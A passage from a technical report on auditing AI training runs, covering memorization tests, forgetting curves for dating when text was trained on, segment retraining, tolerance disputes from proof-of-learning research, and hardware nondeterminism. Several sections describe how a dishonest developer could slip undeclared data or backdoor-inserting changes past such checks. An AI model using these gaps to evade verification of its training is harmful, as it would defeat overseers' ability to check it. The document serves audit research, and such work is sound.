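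The pattern in the 12-billion-weight model could also be predicted from the pattern in the 410-million-weight model. If that holds for other families of models, a verifier could train a small model on a sample of the declared data to learn how strong the signal should be if the declaration is honest, then audit the large model. However, Lesci and colleagues studied only Pythia, and only honest training runs.

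*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tested whether Pythia checkpoints carry a statistical trace of the order of their training data, and found stronger evidence of this at 6.9 billion weights than at 1.4 billion or fewer.

These results make it likely that the tests would work better on larger models. It is less certain that they would work with different training recipes. Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run lowered the learning rate only to a tenth of its peak, while the last stage of OLMo 2's training lowered it to zero. Choi and colleagues also warn that the tests may need adjusting for models that go through a small dataset many times, as image models often do.

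### Comparing with the right unseen text

Both tests rely on comparison text, and so assume, as Lesci and colleagues state explicitly, that the model would have improved equally on the sampled text and the validation text if it had been trained on neither. Choi and colleagues' procedure makes this plausible for whole segments because it uses the certified seed to choose the validation set at random from the declared data.

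The assumption fails when the verifier wants to check one kind of document, such as the safety-related text that a developer advertises. Banaei and colleagues found that their model also improved on scientific papers it had never trained on, because it had trained on other scientific papers. This improvement was 0.042 per token, larger than the 0.023 advantage of papers in the training data over their matched partners. A verifier who compared a sample of declared papers with general web text could therefore credit the developer with training on papers it had skipped. To avoid this error, the verifier needs to compare the sample with held-out papers of the same kind.

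The held-out text must also be absent from the model's training data. Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 tebibytes of it for overlaps of 40 words or more, and replaced the 156 candidate documents they found there. Duplicates make the subtraction bound less precise, because a validation example with a copy in the segment gets a delta it shouldn't have.

Even with good comparison text, it is hard to tell whether a single document was used in training. At the end of the OLMo 2 stage, the document that went into training had gained more than its partner in 85% of the pairs where the model had seen a new document once. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, Banaei and colleagues caught only 3.8% of the documents used in training, even with the original run for comparison. They estimated that 13 matched pairs would be enough to detect training on a collection 80% of the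 time, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. The audit tests also benefit from combining examples, because they count thousands of them rather than judging each one.

The memorization delta can be computed for text the developer did not declare. A verifier with copies of the 20,000 biology papers could compute their deltas at every checkpoint, compare them with those of similar unseen papers, and look for a segment where they jump. Unlike Banaei and colleagues, the verifier would not have a matching run trained without the papers. When Banaei and colleagues used only the checkpoint from before the 50-billion-token stage as a reference, they needed 87 pairs instead of 13. Consecutive checkpoints in an audit would usually be much closer together, which should help, and the verifier would have far more than 87 papers. The jump would be easiest to find if the papers fell within a few segments, and harder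 if they were scattered over hundreds.

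## Dating a document's training from how the model forgets it

If the developer saved too few checkpoints, or the jump in a document's memorization score is too faint, the verifier cannot tell from the jump alone when the model trained on the document. The score falls gradually after the jump, so later checkpoints still hold some evidence. The verifier can use this decline, called the document's forgetting curve, to estimate how long ago the model last trained on the document.

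Researchers first studied forgetting for reasons other than dating training data. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted how often an image classifier labelled a training picture correctly and later got it wrong. This happened repeatedly with some pictures and never with others. In a study of privacy, *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) found that examples a model had not trained on recently became harder for an attacker to identify as training data.

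### Reading a curve

Suppose a verifier tracks two groups of documents across eight checkpoints. At each one it computes the group's average memorization score and subtracts the average for unseen documents of the same kind. The numbers here are invented:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All used in segment 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
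| Some used in every segment | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

With all eight checkpoints, the verifier can date the first group from the jump alone. If the developer saved only checkpoints 3, 6 and 8, the verifier sees 0, 0.04 and 0.03. It knows the training happened between checkpoints 3 and 6, but needs the rate of forgetting to narrow this down.

A verifier can measure how fast the model forgets by testing it on similar declared documents, because the certified seed determines when the developer should have trained on them. Suppose these documents score 0.08 at the end of the segment that used them, 0.05 one segment later and 0.04 two segments later. If the document being dated scores 0.04 at checkpoint 6, that suggests the developer trained on it in segment 4.

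The second group has no peak. At every checkpoint, its average mixes a few documents from recent training with many from earlier training, so the verifier can tell that the model trained on the group but not when.

### An experiment with known dates

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) measured forgetting curves in models whose training they controlled. They trained language models with 1 billion or 8 billion weights on web text, with extra texts inserted, such as book passages, invented biographies and test questions. They inserted each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, chosen at random, so the texts they left out provide a fair comparison. The insertions totaled about 80 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller of their two datasets, which had 100 billion tokens.

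For six of the 1-billion-weight models, they inserted texts during only one half or one quarter of training. They saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps up to step 48,000, or six per quarter. They then tracked the texts they had inserted 256 times, or about once every 47 steps when the insertions were confined to one quarter.

They used two measures. The first was the average log-likelihood per token of Wikipedia passages, which is the loss with its sign reversed. The second used pairs of sentences with the same meaning but different wording. Wei and colleagues had inserted one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, into the training data, and the second measure was how often the model gave that sentence the higher probability. A model that had trained on neither sentence would do so about half the time.

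In all four models with insertions in a single quarter, both measures rose while the copies were being inserted and then fell, so the peak marked the end of the exposure. When the insertions came only in the first quarter, the finished model showed no memorization of the texts. When they came only in the last quarter, the finished model had memorized more than a model that received the same number of copies spread over the whole run.

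A verifier who tests only the finished model could therefore miss even heavily repeated text from early in training, which makes early checkpoints valuable. But these curves come from 1-billion-weight models and texts repeated 256 times, so they don't show how fast a model forgets text that appears only once.

### Training order in a finished model

A verifier can detect traces of early training for much longer by combining a very large number of texts. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* describes a test for whether someone's model derives from a known one. A palimpsest is a parchment that someone has erased and written on again. Later training similarly covers earlier training without fully removing it, so a model should on average give higher probability to text it trained on later.

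The test works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of training texts whose positions in the training order are known.
2. Compute the log-likelihood of each text under the model in question.
3. Subtract its log-likelihood under an unrelated reference model. This removes much of the variation that arises because some texts are easier to predict than others.
4. Rank the texts by the result and by training position, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.

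A random shuffle of the training data makes an exact p-value possible. If the model had nothing to do with this training run, the real order would be no more likely to match its log-likelihoods than any other order. One can reshuffle the positions 999 times and compare how strongly each order correlates with the log-likelihoods. If the real order gives the highest correlation, the p-value is 1 in 1,000. The researchers instead used a standard formula that gives much smaller p-values without reshuffling. The result doesn't depend on what the texts are about.

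The test was applied to more than 40 models that third parties had made by fine-tuning (training further on a smaller dataset) versions of Pythia and OLMo with 1 billion to 12 billion weights. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six. Four of the six were fine-tuned from the 1.4-billion-weight Pythia, the smallest size tested in that family. Three of those four had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text, with losses between 4.5 and 5.6, compared with about 3 for the original model.

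The trace also survived much further training. The researchers tested for the order of the first pass through the data in OLMo models with 7 billion weights that had since trained on much more reshuffled data. After another 544 billion tokens, the p-value was below 10⁻¹⁰. For a later version, after another 2.3 trillion tokens, it was below 10⁻⁴, and the test needed 256 million tokens of sample text. Wei and colleagues found no memorization after a much shorter gap, but they looked for clear memorization in a limited set of texts, while this test can detect a very slight tendency across millions.

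The study also found an error in a public model's documentation. EleutherAI describes one 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model as trained on a version of its dataset with duplicates removed, but the model's log-likelihoods matched the order of the version that still contained them, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. An auditor would check a declared dataset in a similar way, although the researchers here had access to both candidate datasets.

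An auditor should demand a p-value much smaller than 10⁻⁸, because the certified seed lets the developer choose among 4.3 billion data orders. The best of these would match an unrelated model with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ by luck. Even 2⁶⁴ tries would reach only about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, still far from 10⁻⁶⁰.

The auditor can run this test on the finished model alone. But undeclared documents have no position in the order, so the test would miss them, as would the order test and the subtraction bound.

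### One document or thousands

These tiny p-values come from weak correlations, typically between 0.001 and 0.1. At a correlation of 0.1, training position accounts for about 1% of the variation in how the texts rank. Reaching a p-value of 10⁻⁸ takes about 3,000 texts at a correlation of 0.1, about 300,000 at 0.01 and about 30 million at 0.001.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how well a verifier could date undeclared documents from a single checkpoint. Suppose the developer used n texts at about the same time. The verifier compares their average log-likelihood with that of similar declared texts whose dates it knows. If the log-likelihood rises in a straight line with training position, and its correlation with position is r, the standard error of the estimated date is about

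0.29 / (r · √n)

as a fraction of the whole run. The 0.29 is the standard deviation of a date picked at random, so an estimate with a larger error than that is worse than guessing the middle of the run.

At r = 0.1, the error for one text is 2.9 times the length of the run. For 1,000 texts it is 9% of the run, and for 20,000 it is 2%. At r = 0.01, the error is still 20% with 20,000 texts. Real forgetting is steepest soon after training, so estimates should be more precise than these figures for recent dates and less precise for old ones.

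If the developer trained on the 20,000 biology papers together, one passage from each might, in the best case, date them to within 2% of a ten-trillion-token run, which is 200 billion tokens or 20 segments of 10 billion. Using more of each paper would help, though passages from the same paper are not independent evidence. If the developer spread the papers evenly through the run instead, the estimate would fall near the middle and mean very little.

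None of the studies tried to date undeclared text in this way, but Wei and colleagues tested how well a finished model's loss separates texts it trained on from texts it did not. The table gives the probability that a passage they inserted into the training data, from a little-read book, has a lower loss than one they left out. Guessing would give 0.5. Both models trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies in training | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
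|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 8 billion weights | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A passage that appeared once in training is almost indistinguishable from one that never appeared, so trying to date it is unlikely to work. The number of copies needed for dating also depends on the size of the dataset. Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies left a weaker trace in a model trained on 500 billion tokens than in one trained on 100 billion, and commercial training runs use many times more tokens.

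### Dating information instead of wording

These methods measure the loss on a particular text, so they work best if the verifier has the exact wording the developer used. Wei and colleagues also trained models on reworded versions of the biographies and of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. They used a commercial language model to reword each copy differently.

When asked to pick out one missing detail in a biography, given all the others, the 8-billion-weight model was right 89% of the time after training on reworded versions and 100% of the time after training on exact copies. Given only the person's name, the model trained on rewordings did better than the one trained on exact copies when the number of copies was high. But on the original MMLU questions, the models trained on rewordings did no better than guessing. A verifier that tests only the original wording could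 therefore miss that a model had learned from a reworded version.

A possible alternative is to examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-weight Llama model from Meta on six datasets, one after another. The datasets contained questions and answers about 16,000 famous people, with made-up names replacing the real ones so that the model could not use what it had learned about them earlier. The researchers then asked the model a new kind of question about each person and recorded its activations.

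Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on these activations to tell people in the first dataset from people in the sixth. The probes were right over 90% of the time on people they had not been trained on, compared with 50% for guessing. Neighbouring datasets were harder to tell apart, especially the early ones. They found that differences in the model's confidence and in the size of the activations explained only a small part of the result.

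They then trained the model for another 30 passes on all six datasets mixed together, and the probes' accuracy fell to about 63%. With more natural-sounding made-up names, it fell from about 80% to about 60%. The probes are still useful for a group of people who all come from the same dataset. A verifier could test 100 of them, and the chance of getting 63 or more right by luck is about 0.6%.

A verifier could train such probes on declared documents with known dates and then apply them to the subjects of the excluded ones. But the experiments used short fine-tuning stages, each about different people. The developer shuffles pretraining data, so most subjects come up throughout the run, which is more like the mixed stage. The declared data may also cover some of the same biology as the hidden papers, and the verifier could not tell from the probes which source the model learned from.

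The probes were also poor at dating specific examples. In another experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues included every person in both training stages and varied only which questions appeared in each. The probes placed a training question in the right stage only about 60% of the time, and mixed training removed even this weak signal.

### What disturbs the clock

The activations mainly reflect when a model was last trained on a dataset, not when it was first trained on it. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained again on an earlier dataset as a seventh stage, the activations for the people in it moved to the position of the most recent data. Heavy training long ago can also resemble light training more recently. Giving one stage 15 passes through its data instead of 5 moved the activations for its people further in the "recent" direction.

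Models also forget texts at different rates. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied passages that Pythia models can recite word for word. They split each change in a passage's loss into the part due to the passage itself and the part due to everything else in training. For passages that appeared more than five times in the data, the other training text kept pushing the loss back up, so the model needed the repetitions to keep them. For passages that appeared five times or fewer, the effect of the other text averaged out to around zero, and the model kept them without much repetition. The push towards forgetting was weaker in larger models.

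A rare passage that the model has memorized can therefore look more recent than it is, and a common one can look older. The evidence for this is limited because Eichin and colleagues analysed only 32 passages of each type per model and simulated the training on each passage at saved checkpoints instead of tracing its real appearances. They also chose passages that the finished model had memorized, so we can learn little from their results about the many rare texts that models forget.

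In the 1-billion-weight Pythia model, the loss on this study's rare memorized passages was already lower than on comparison passages after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps. Most of them could not have appeared by then, since each occurs at most five times in the whole dataset. They were probably easier to predict from the start, or similar to other text. A low loss at one checkpoint is therefore weak evidence of when the model trained on a passage, and the verifier should look at how the loss changes between checkpoints.

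The rate of forgetting also depends on what the model trains on next. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a 4-billion-weight Qwen model invented facts one at a time, such as a metal that melts when it gets cold. They taught each fact either by repeating one statement or with 24 varied examples, then taught ten more facts in one of the same two ways. When they had taught the first fact by repetition, the model later answered 9.0% of questions about it correctly if the ten later facts were also taught by repetition, and 47.8% if they were taught with varied examples. How they taught the first fact made no clear difference.

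A verifier therefore cannot apply a forgetting rate from one training run to another. Even within a run, the rate may change if the developer changes the mixture of data, so the verifier should estimate it using declared documents from the same stretch of training as the document being dated. The fine-tuning in this experiment was much more concentrated than pretraining, so the effect in an ordinary run may be smaller.

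O'Neill and colleagues also found that a model's loss still shows evidence of a fact after the model stops answering questions about it correctly. In 54 cases, the model failed every question about a fact it had learned from repeated statements, but in the median case it kept 69% of the log-likelihood gain from first learning the fact. A verifier looking for old training should therefore measure the loss instead of asking questions.

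Sometimes a model's memory of a text strengthens long after it trained on that text. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, on Wikipedia text where they had inserted email addresses, each exactly once. At every tenth of the training, they gave the model 25,000 short prompts and checked which of the addresses appeared in its output. Some addresses did not appear at the first checkpoint after the model trained on them but did at a later one, which the researchers call assisted memorization. Late in training, this was about three times as common as memorization at that first checkpoint. Forgotten addresses sometimes reappeared as well.

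Other text with overlapping words caused most of these delayed appearances. For four such addresses, Borkar and colleagues repeated the training that came after the address and before the model first output it, using different text each time. The address became extractable in only about 36% of the repeats. They then removed later training text that contained the names in 177 assisted addresses. After retraining, only 10 of the addresses still appeared.

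Related text in the declared data could also mislead a verifier looking for the biology papers. If a segment quotes the papers or contains other work by the same researchers, the papers' scores could rise there even if the developer trained on them much earlier or not at all. The verifier can search the segment for phrases shared with the papers, drop the papers that overlap, and compute the scores again. If the jump remains, hidden training in that segment becomes a more likely explanation.

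## Finding and re-running suspicious stretches of training

The memorization tests and forgetting curves require the verifier to measure the model's loss on a text, so they cannot reveal undeclared documents that the verifier does not have.

Choi and colleagues use segment retraining to find such additions. The verifier has enough compute to retrain only a few segments, so it first chooses them using two screens that take little compute.

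### Two cheap screens

The first screen measures how far the weights moved in each segment, using the Euclidean distance between the checkpoints at its start and end, ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖. This needs no training data and almost no computing power. The verifier compares each segment with its neighbours and flags any that stand out.

A verifier can roughly estimate how large a spike to expect. If a segment contains 50% more training steps than the developer declared, and every step pushes the weights in the same direction, the weights end up 50% farther from their starting point. If the steps point in unrelated directions, the distance grows with the square root of the number of steps, so the increase is about 22%. With 5% more steps, the increase is only 2.5% to 5%, which the verifier can notice only if neighbouring segments normally differ by less.

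The second screen is the validation loss, which should fall smoothly from checkpoint to checkpoint. The verifier flags any segment where it jumps or drops suddenly. This screen needs no extra computation because the verifier has already computed these losses for the memorization tests. Using the same validation examples at every checkpoint keeps sampling noise out of the curve. A smooth curve is weak evidence of honesty because interpolated checkpoints can also produce one.

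Choi and colleagues leave to future work the question of how far a segment should deviate before the verifier flags it. They say the best threshold depends on the budget, because a stricter one means retraining more honest segments.

### Retraining a segment

To retrain segment i, the verifier:

1. loads the reported checkpoint Wᵢ₋₁, including the optimizer state;
2. trains on the declared data for that segment, in the declared order and with the declared code and settings;
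3. compares the resulting weights, Ŵᵢ, with the reported checkpoint Wᵢ.

The comparison uses the reproduction error:

reproduction error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / [ ½ · ( ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ ) ]

The numerator is the gap between the two end points, and the denominator is the average distance the two runs moved. Dividing by this distance matters because a gap that is trivial early in training, when the weights move a lot, could be serious late in training, when they barely move.

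For example, suppose a model has two weights, which start the segment at (1.00, 2.00) and reach (1.30, 2.40) in the reported checkpoint, a distance of 0.500. The verifier's re-run ends at (1.28, 2.39), a distance of 0.480 from the start. The two end points are 0.0224 apart, and the average distance moved is 0.490, so the reproduction error is 0.0224 / 0.490, or about 0.046. A perfect match would give 0. Two runs that moved equally far at right angles would give 1.41, and two that moved in opposite directions would give 2.

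Hardware noise gives even honest re-runs some error, so the verifier needs a tolerance, ε. A segment counts as reproducible if an honest re-run has an error below ε with probability greater than 1 − δ, for some small δ. With a larger ε, the verifier accepts more false transcripts but rejects fewer honest developers.

The verifier can estimate the noise by re-running the segment several times and measuring how far apart the results are. If the developer was honest and used the same hardware, its reported checkpoint is one more run of the same segment. If the verifier re-runs the segment 19 times, such a checkpoint would lie farther from the rest than any re-run does in one segment out of 20, by chance.

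Nineteen re-runs per segment would take a lot of compute. Choi and colleagues suggest repeating the retraining after a segment has failed once, to confirm that the reported checkpoint is a clear outlier.

### What the addition experiments found

Choi and colleagues tested these checks on their GPT-2 model. They picked one of its 18 segments (the first, tenth or last) and trained it on undeclared text as well as the declared text. One version added 50% more web text of the same kind, or about 245 million tokens, and the other added 5% of code from GitHub, or about 25 million tokens. They repeated each version with four random seeds and compared the results with honest training.

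A similar experiment used the 70-million-weight Pythia model, whose checkpoints divide the run into 143 segments. It added one thirty-second (about 3%) more text of the same kind to the first, the 72nd or the last segment, and used five random seeds.

| | GPT-2, 50% more web text or 5% GitHub code | Pythia, 3% more text of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization test on declared data | No difference | Not reported |
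| Weight change | Spike at the altered segment | Spike reported only for the segment in the middle of training |
| Validation loss | Not reported | Not reported |
| Retraining | Larger gap than between honest re-runs | Larger gap than between honest re-runs |

Retraining was more reliable than the weight-change screen. The screen only works if the neighbouring segments provide a steady baseline, which is less likely at the start of a run, when the learning rate is still rising and the weights are changing quickly. At the end of a run, the low learning rate makes any extra weight change small. These are plausible reasons for the missing spikes in Pythia, but the experiment didn't test them.

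These results measure additions as a share of a segment, so they may not hold for the same amount of text in a larger segment. In GPT-2, 25 million tokens of code stood out against 490 million declared tokens, but the same code would be only 0.25% of a 10-billion-token segment. If the developer put all 20,000 biology papers into one segment of that size, they would add 2%, a smaller share than any addition in these experiments. The tests also used small models on a few graphics cards, and a large cluster may be noisier.

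### When no segment stands out

The weight-change screen can miss data substitution. If a developer swaps the data in a segment but keeps the amount of training as declared, the weights move about as far as expected.

The subtraction bound may show that declared text is missing, but only if enough is missing. Retraining should also reveal a substitution, since the declared data would lead to different weights. Choi and colleagues inferred this from the 50% addition experiment but did not run a substitution experiment.

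The other problem arises when every segment contains undeclared text. Suppose an honest run would move the weights by about 40 units in each segment, and the undeclared text raises this to 42 in every segment. No segment stands out from its neighbours, and the verifier doesn't know that the figure should have been 40 because it has never seen the honest run.

Choi and colleagues have the verifier retrain some randomly chosen segments in addition to the flagged ones. If the developer altered every segment, retraining any one of them will reveal it. The random segments also show how far the declared data should move the weights, which gives the verifier a baseline for the whole curve.

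### How many segments to retrain

The random sample also has to catch alterations that the screens missed in only some of the segments. Suppose a run has m segments, the developer altered s of them, and the verifier retrains q chosen at random. The chance that the sample contains at least one altered segment is

P = 1 − C(m − s, q) / C(m, q)

where C(m, q) is the number of ways to choose q segments out of m. The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain no altered segment. For a run with 143 segments, like Pythia, this gives:

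| Altered segments | Retrain 10 (7% of training compute) | Retrain 30 (21%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 21% |
| 5 | 31% | 70% |
| 14 | 66% | 97% |
| 28 | 90% | 99.9% |

Random retraining therefore works well when the developer altered a substantial part of the run, but poorly when the developer altered only one segment. To have a 95% chance of catching one altered segment, the verifier would have to retrain 136 of the 143 segments, almost the whole run. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol would not detect a modest amount of extra data in a small number of segments.

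These probabilities also assume that retraining an altered segment always exposes the alteration. If it does so only half the time, the chance of catching at least one of 14 altered segments with 10 re-runs falls from 66% to about 40%. Spreading a fixed amount of hidden text over more segments makes the verifier more likely to pick an altered one, but less likely to recognize it because each segment changes less.

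Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) apply the same formula to false alarms in *OVIG*, a system for checking fine-tuning that a customer has outsourced to another company. If the tolerance is slightly too strict and would reject one honest segment out of 143, a verifier that retrains 10 has a 7% chance of picking that segment. It has the same chance of catching a developer that altered one segment, so one failed re-run is not enough to accuse anyone. Re-running the failed segment would help tell noise from false data.

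The compute needed for retraining grows in proportion to the number of segments the verifier retrains. Ten re-runs take 7% of the compute used for the original training, and the memorization tests take about another 1.3%. *Training Witnesses* describes saving checkpoints and replaying training from them as resource-intensive for both the developer and the verifier.

### Disputes over the tolerance

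Jia and colleagues' original proof-of-learning scheme used the same tolerance for hardware noise at every step of training. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that this leaves room for forgeries. The noise varies during training, so a tolerance wide enough for the noisiest steps is too loose for the others, and a false step can pass as noise.

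Fang and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, a best tolerance exists for each step. Suppose a verifier wants to accept at least 99% of honest updates and at most 1% of forged ones. There is a minimum tolerance that meets the first goal and a maximum that meets the second. If the minimum is larger than the maximum, no tolerance meets both goals.

Their proof doesn't provide a way to compute these values, which depend on the hardware, the software and the weights at each step. They conclude that nobody can build a provably robust scheme without better understanding how neural networks train. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* later suggested testing these claims.

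Fang and colleagues also proposed a partial remedy, which sets the tolerance to a multiple, α, of the distance the weights moved, using the smaller of the developer's and the verifier's distances. With α = 1, this blocked every attack they knew of. Choi and colleagues' reproduction error applies the same idea but uses the average of the two distances.

However, a multiple of 1 is far too loose for checking data, because it guarantees only that the two updates point less than 60 degrees apart. With α = 0.1, the angle must be under 6 degrees. The remedy blocks forgeries in which almost no training took place, but a verifier looking for undeclared documents needs to catch a developer that did nearly all the declared training and a little more.

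The critique gives another reason to include random picks among the segments to re-run. The original scheme saved effort by re-running only the largest updates in each epoch, on the theory that false steps tend to be large. When the verifier checked five updates per epoch, Fang and colleagues could arrange for it to pick only valid ones, so it missed all the false steps. A verifier that retrained only the segments with weight-change spikes would have the same weakness.

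Their paper also replies to an earlier attack, which worked with 100 steps between checkpoints and a tolerance that let the weights differ by 10%. In one of their tests, the attack failed with 10 steps between checkpoints and a 1% tolerance. The verifier therefore has to set, or at least approve, the tolerance and the checkpoint interval.

Su and colleagues measured how much room a weight-based tolerance leaves as the replayed stretch gets longer. They set the tolerance from honest re-runs on different graphics processors (GPUs). They then simulated a dishonest trainer that pushed the weights as far as the tolerance allowed, trying to flip 100 predictions about which the model was nearly undecided. On a 4-billion-weight Qwen language model, it flipped:

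| Steps between checks | 1 | 10 | 100 | 400 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions flipped | 0% | 5% | 13% | 31% | 100% |

Choi and colleagues' segments are 1,000 steps long, which falls between the last two columns. The comparison isn't exact, because Su and colleagues trained only a small part of the model, and a verifier using the developer's own type of hardware could set a tighter tolerance. Flipping a nearly tied prediction is also much easier than teaching a model hazardous biology. But the trend suggests the verifier should prefer short segments. In the same setting, the trainer flipped 86% of the predictions with or without a memorization test, so the test offered no protection.

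One solution is to compare gradients instead of weights. After re-running a stretch, the verifier computes the gradient on the same batch at both the re-run's end point and the developer's saved checkpoint, then looks at the whole distribution of differences, not just the total distance. This makes a deviation in a few weights harder to miss.

They set the limits using honest re-runs on ten types of GPU, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. After calibration on 100 steps, the limits rejected at most 0.433% of the next 3,000 honest steps. Even after they tripled the limits for a safety margin, the dishonest trainer flipped none of the 100 predictions at any length up to 2,000 steps.

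This is the strongest published reply to the critique so far, but it doesn't settle the question for pretraining audits, because Su and colleagues tested fine-tuning and none of their tests involved hidden training on extra documents. They also warn that limits set for one model, training recipe or type of hardware may not hold after a substantial change. When they applied limits set on a mathematics dataset to a general one, the false rejection rate rose to 1.1%.

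Choi and colleagues also note that their protocol cannot detect small changes to the weights, including ones that insert a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers). It might also miss extra training if the developer used a lower learning rate than it declared for part of the run, because the lower rate would shrink the spike in the weight-change screen. Retraining that segment at the declared rate should expose the mismatch, but the verifier would have no particular reason to pick it. They leave open whether a developer could use the lower rate without harming the model. Baker and colleagues list testing for code and data designed to fool a partial re-run as an unsolved research problem.

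### Re-running on other hardware

The verifier needs a tolerance because a re-run usually doesn't give exactly the same weights as the original. Computers round numbers, and the order of the calculations affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00 and then adds another 0.004, it rounds the result back to 1.00 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. GPUs split large sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different types of GPU split them differently. Delays in reading memory can also change the order of the additions.

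*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) tested whether training runs can be repeated exactly, using an image classifier with 23 million weights and a GPT-2 model with 117 million. With the same software, random seed and deterministic settings, repeated runs on one type of GPU gave identical weights, but runs on three different types of Nvidia GPU drifted apart. These runs differed less than runs with different data orders, which suggests that verifiers may be able to distinguish changes to the data from hardware noise.

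They then found a way to remove the differences between GPU types. The developer and the auditor both calculate in 64-bit precision and round each layer's result to 32 bits, which erases most of the discrepancies. Occasionally a value falls so close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers that one GPU rounds it up and another rounds it down. The developer therefore logs its rounding decisions, and the auditor copies them in these cases. The auditor needed at most about 25 such corrections per training step. With this method, all three types of GPU produced exactly the same weights for both models.

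If retraining could reproduce the weights exactly, the tolerance would be zero, and even one undeclared document would cause a mismatch in the segment that contained it, as long as it changed the weights. If the developer had spread the biology papers over every segment, re-running any one of them would reveal a mismatch. Papers confined to one segment would still be hard to find, because the verifier would have to pick that segment.

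The method adds time and storage that matter at scale. The developer's training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as ordinary training, and the audit took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The log for GPT-2 used about 18 megabytes per step, less than a hundredth of the space needed to save the weights at every step.

But Srivastava and colleagues used batches of only 512 tokens. If the log grows in proportion to the batch, Choi and colleagues' batches of 491,520 tokens would need about 17 gigabytes per step, or 17 terabytes per segment. That is more than saving the weights at every step would take. The developer also has to record the log during the original run, so the method doesn't work for models that already exist. Srivastava and colleagues have not yet adapted the method to training across many GPUs, which is how developers train all large models.

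Without such a log, the verifier still needs hardware that can re-run a segment, though not reproduce it bit for bit. Choi and colleagues note that the verifier may be unable to get this hardware if the developer uses specialized, proprietary or very expensive machines. Baker and colleagues list trusted clusters for such audits among the infrastructure that still needs to be built.

### Asking the developer for denser checkpoints

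In a variant that Choi and colleagues propose for future work, a verifier without enough compute to retrain a segment asks the developer to re-run it on the developer's own cluster and save checkpoints more often. The verifier applies the same tests to the shorter segments between the new checkpoints, picks one, and repeats the request until the remaining segment is short enough for the verifier to re-run.

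Suppose a segment has 1,000 steps and the developer saves a checkpoint every 100 steps in the first round and every 10 steps in the second. The verifier then needs to re-run only 10 steps, or 1% of the original segment. Shorter segments also build up less hardware noise, so the tolerance can be tighter. If undeclared text made up 2% of the full segment but fell entirely within one 100-step stretch, it would make up about 20% of that stretch, far more than the smallest addition that retraining has caught.

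Nobody appears to have tested this variant, and it gives the developer more control than ordinary retraining does. The developer produces the denser checkpoints after it knows which segment the verifier wants to check, so it could repeat any undeclared training. The verifier would then have to pick the right stretch in each round to find the false part. If only one of the ten stretches in each round contained undeclared text and the screens gave no hint, the verifier would pick correctly twice in a row only 1% of the time.

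The search is easier to direct when runs can be reproduced exactly. In Srivastava and colleagues' method, the developer and the auditor each hash the weights at regular intervals and compare the two lists. If the hashes match at the start of a segment but not at the end, a binary search finds the first mismatch. With a hash at every step, finding the first step where the runs diverge in a 1,000-step segment takes about ten comparisons. But the auditor must first re-run the whole segment, which the recursive variant is meant to avoid.

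## Checking single training steps instead of whole segments

Retraining a segment takes so much compute that the verifier can check only a few segments of the run, and the declared text in a segment dilutes the effect of any small undeclared addition. Since late 2025, several research groups have proposed checking individual training steps instead.

A 10,000-token biology paper is about 0.002% of one of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 segments, but 2% of the single batch that contains it. Checking a single step also limits hardware noise to what builds up in that step.

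Checking single steps also makes random sampling more effective. In the earlier example of a run with 143 segments, retraining ten of them at random had only a 7% chance of catching one altered segment. Suppose that segment has 1,000 steps and undeclared text altered all of them. If the verifier instead uses 1% of the training compute to check steps picked at random from the whole run, its chance of picking at least one altered step is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.996%.

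Storage is the obstacle to checking single steps, because the verifier needs the full state of the model just before any step it re-runs. For the 124-million-weight GPT-2, the weights and Adam's running averages take about 1.5 gigabytes, so saving them at each of the 18,000 steps would take about 27 terabytes.

### A record of every step

*Training Witnesses* avoids this by re-running steps during training, on the developer's own machine. A small program works alongside the training code. At each step, it:

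1. computes fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer state and the batch;
2. waits for the developer's code to carry out the step, then fingerprints the new weights and optimizer state;
3. hashes these fingerprints together with the previous record to get a number between 0 and 1;
4. re-runs the step if the number is 0.01 or less, using the training code that the developer registered at the start, and compares the results;
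5. signs the record and links it to the one before.

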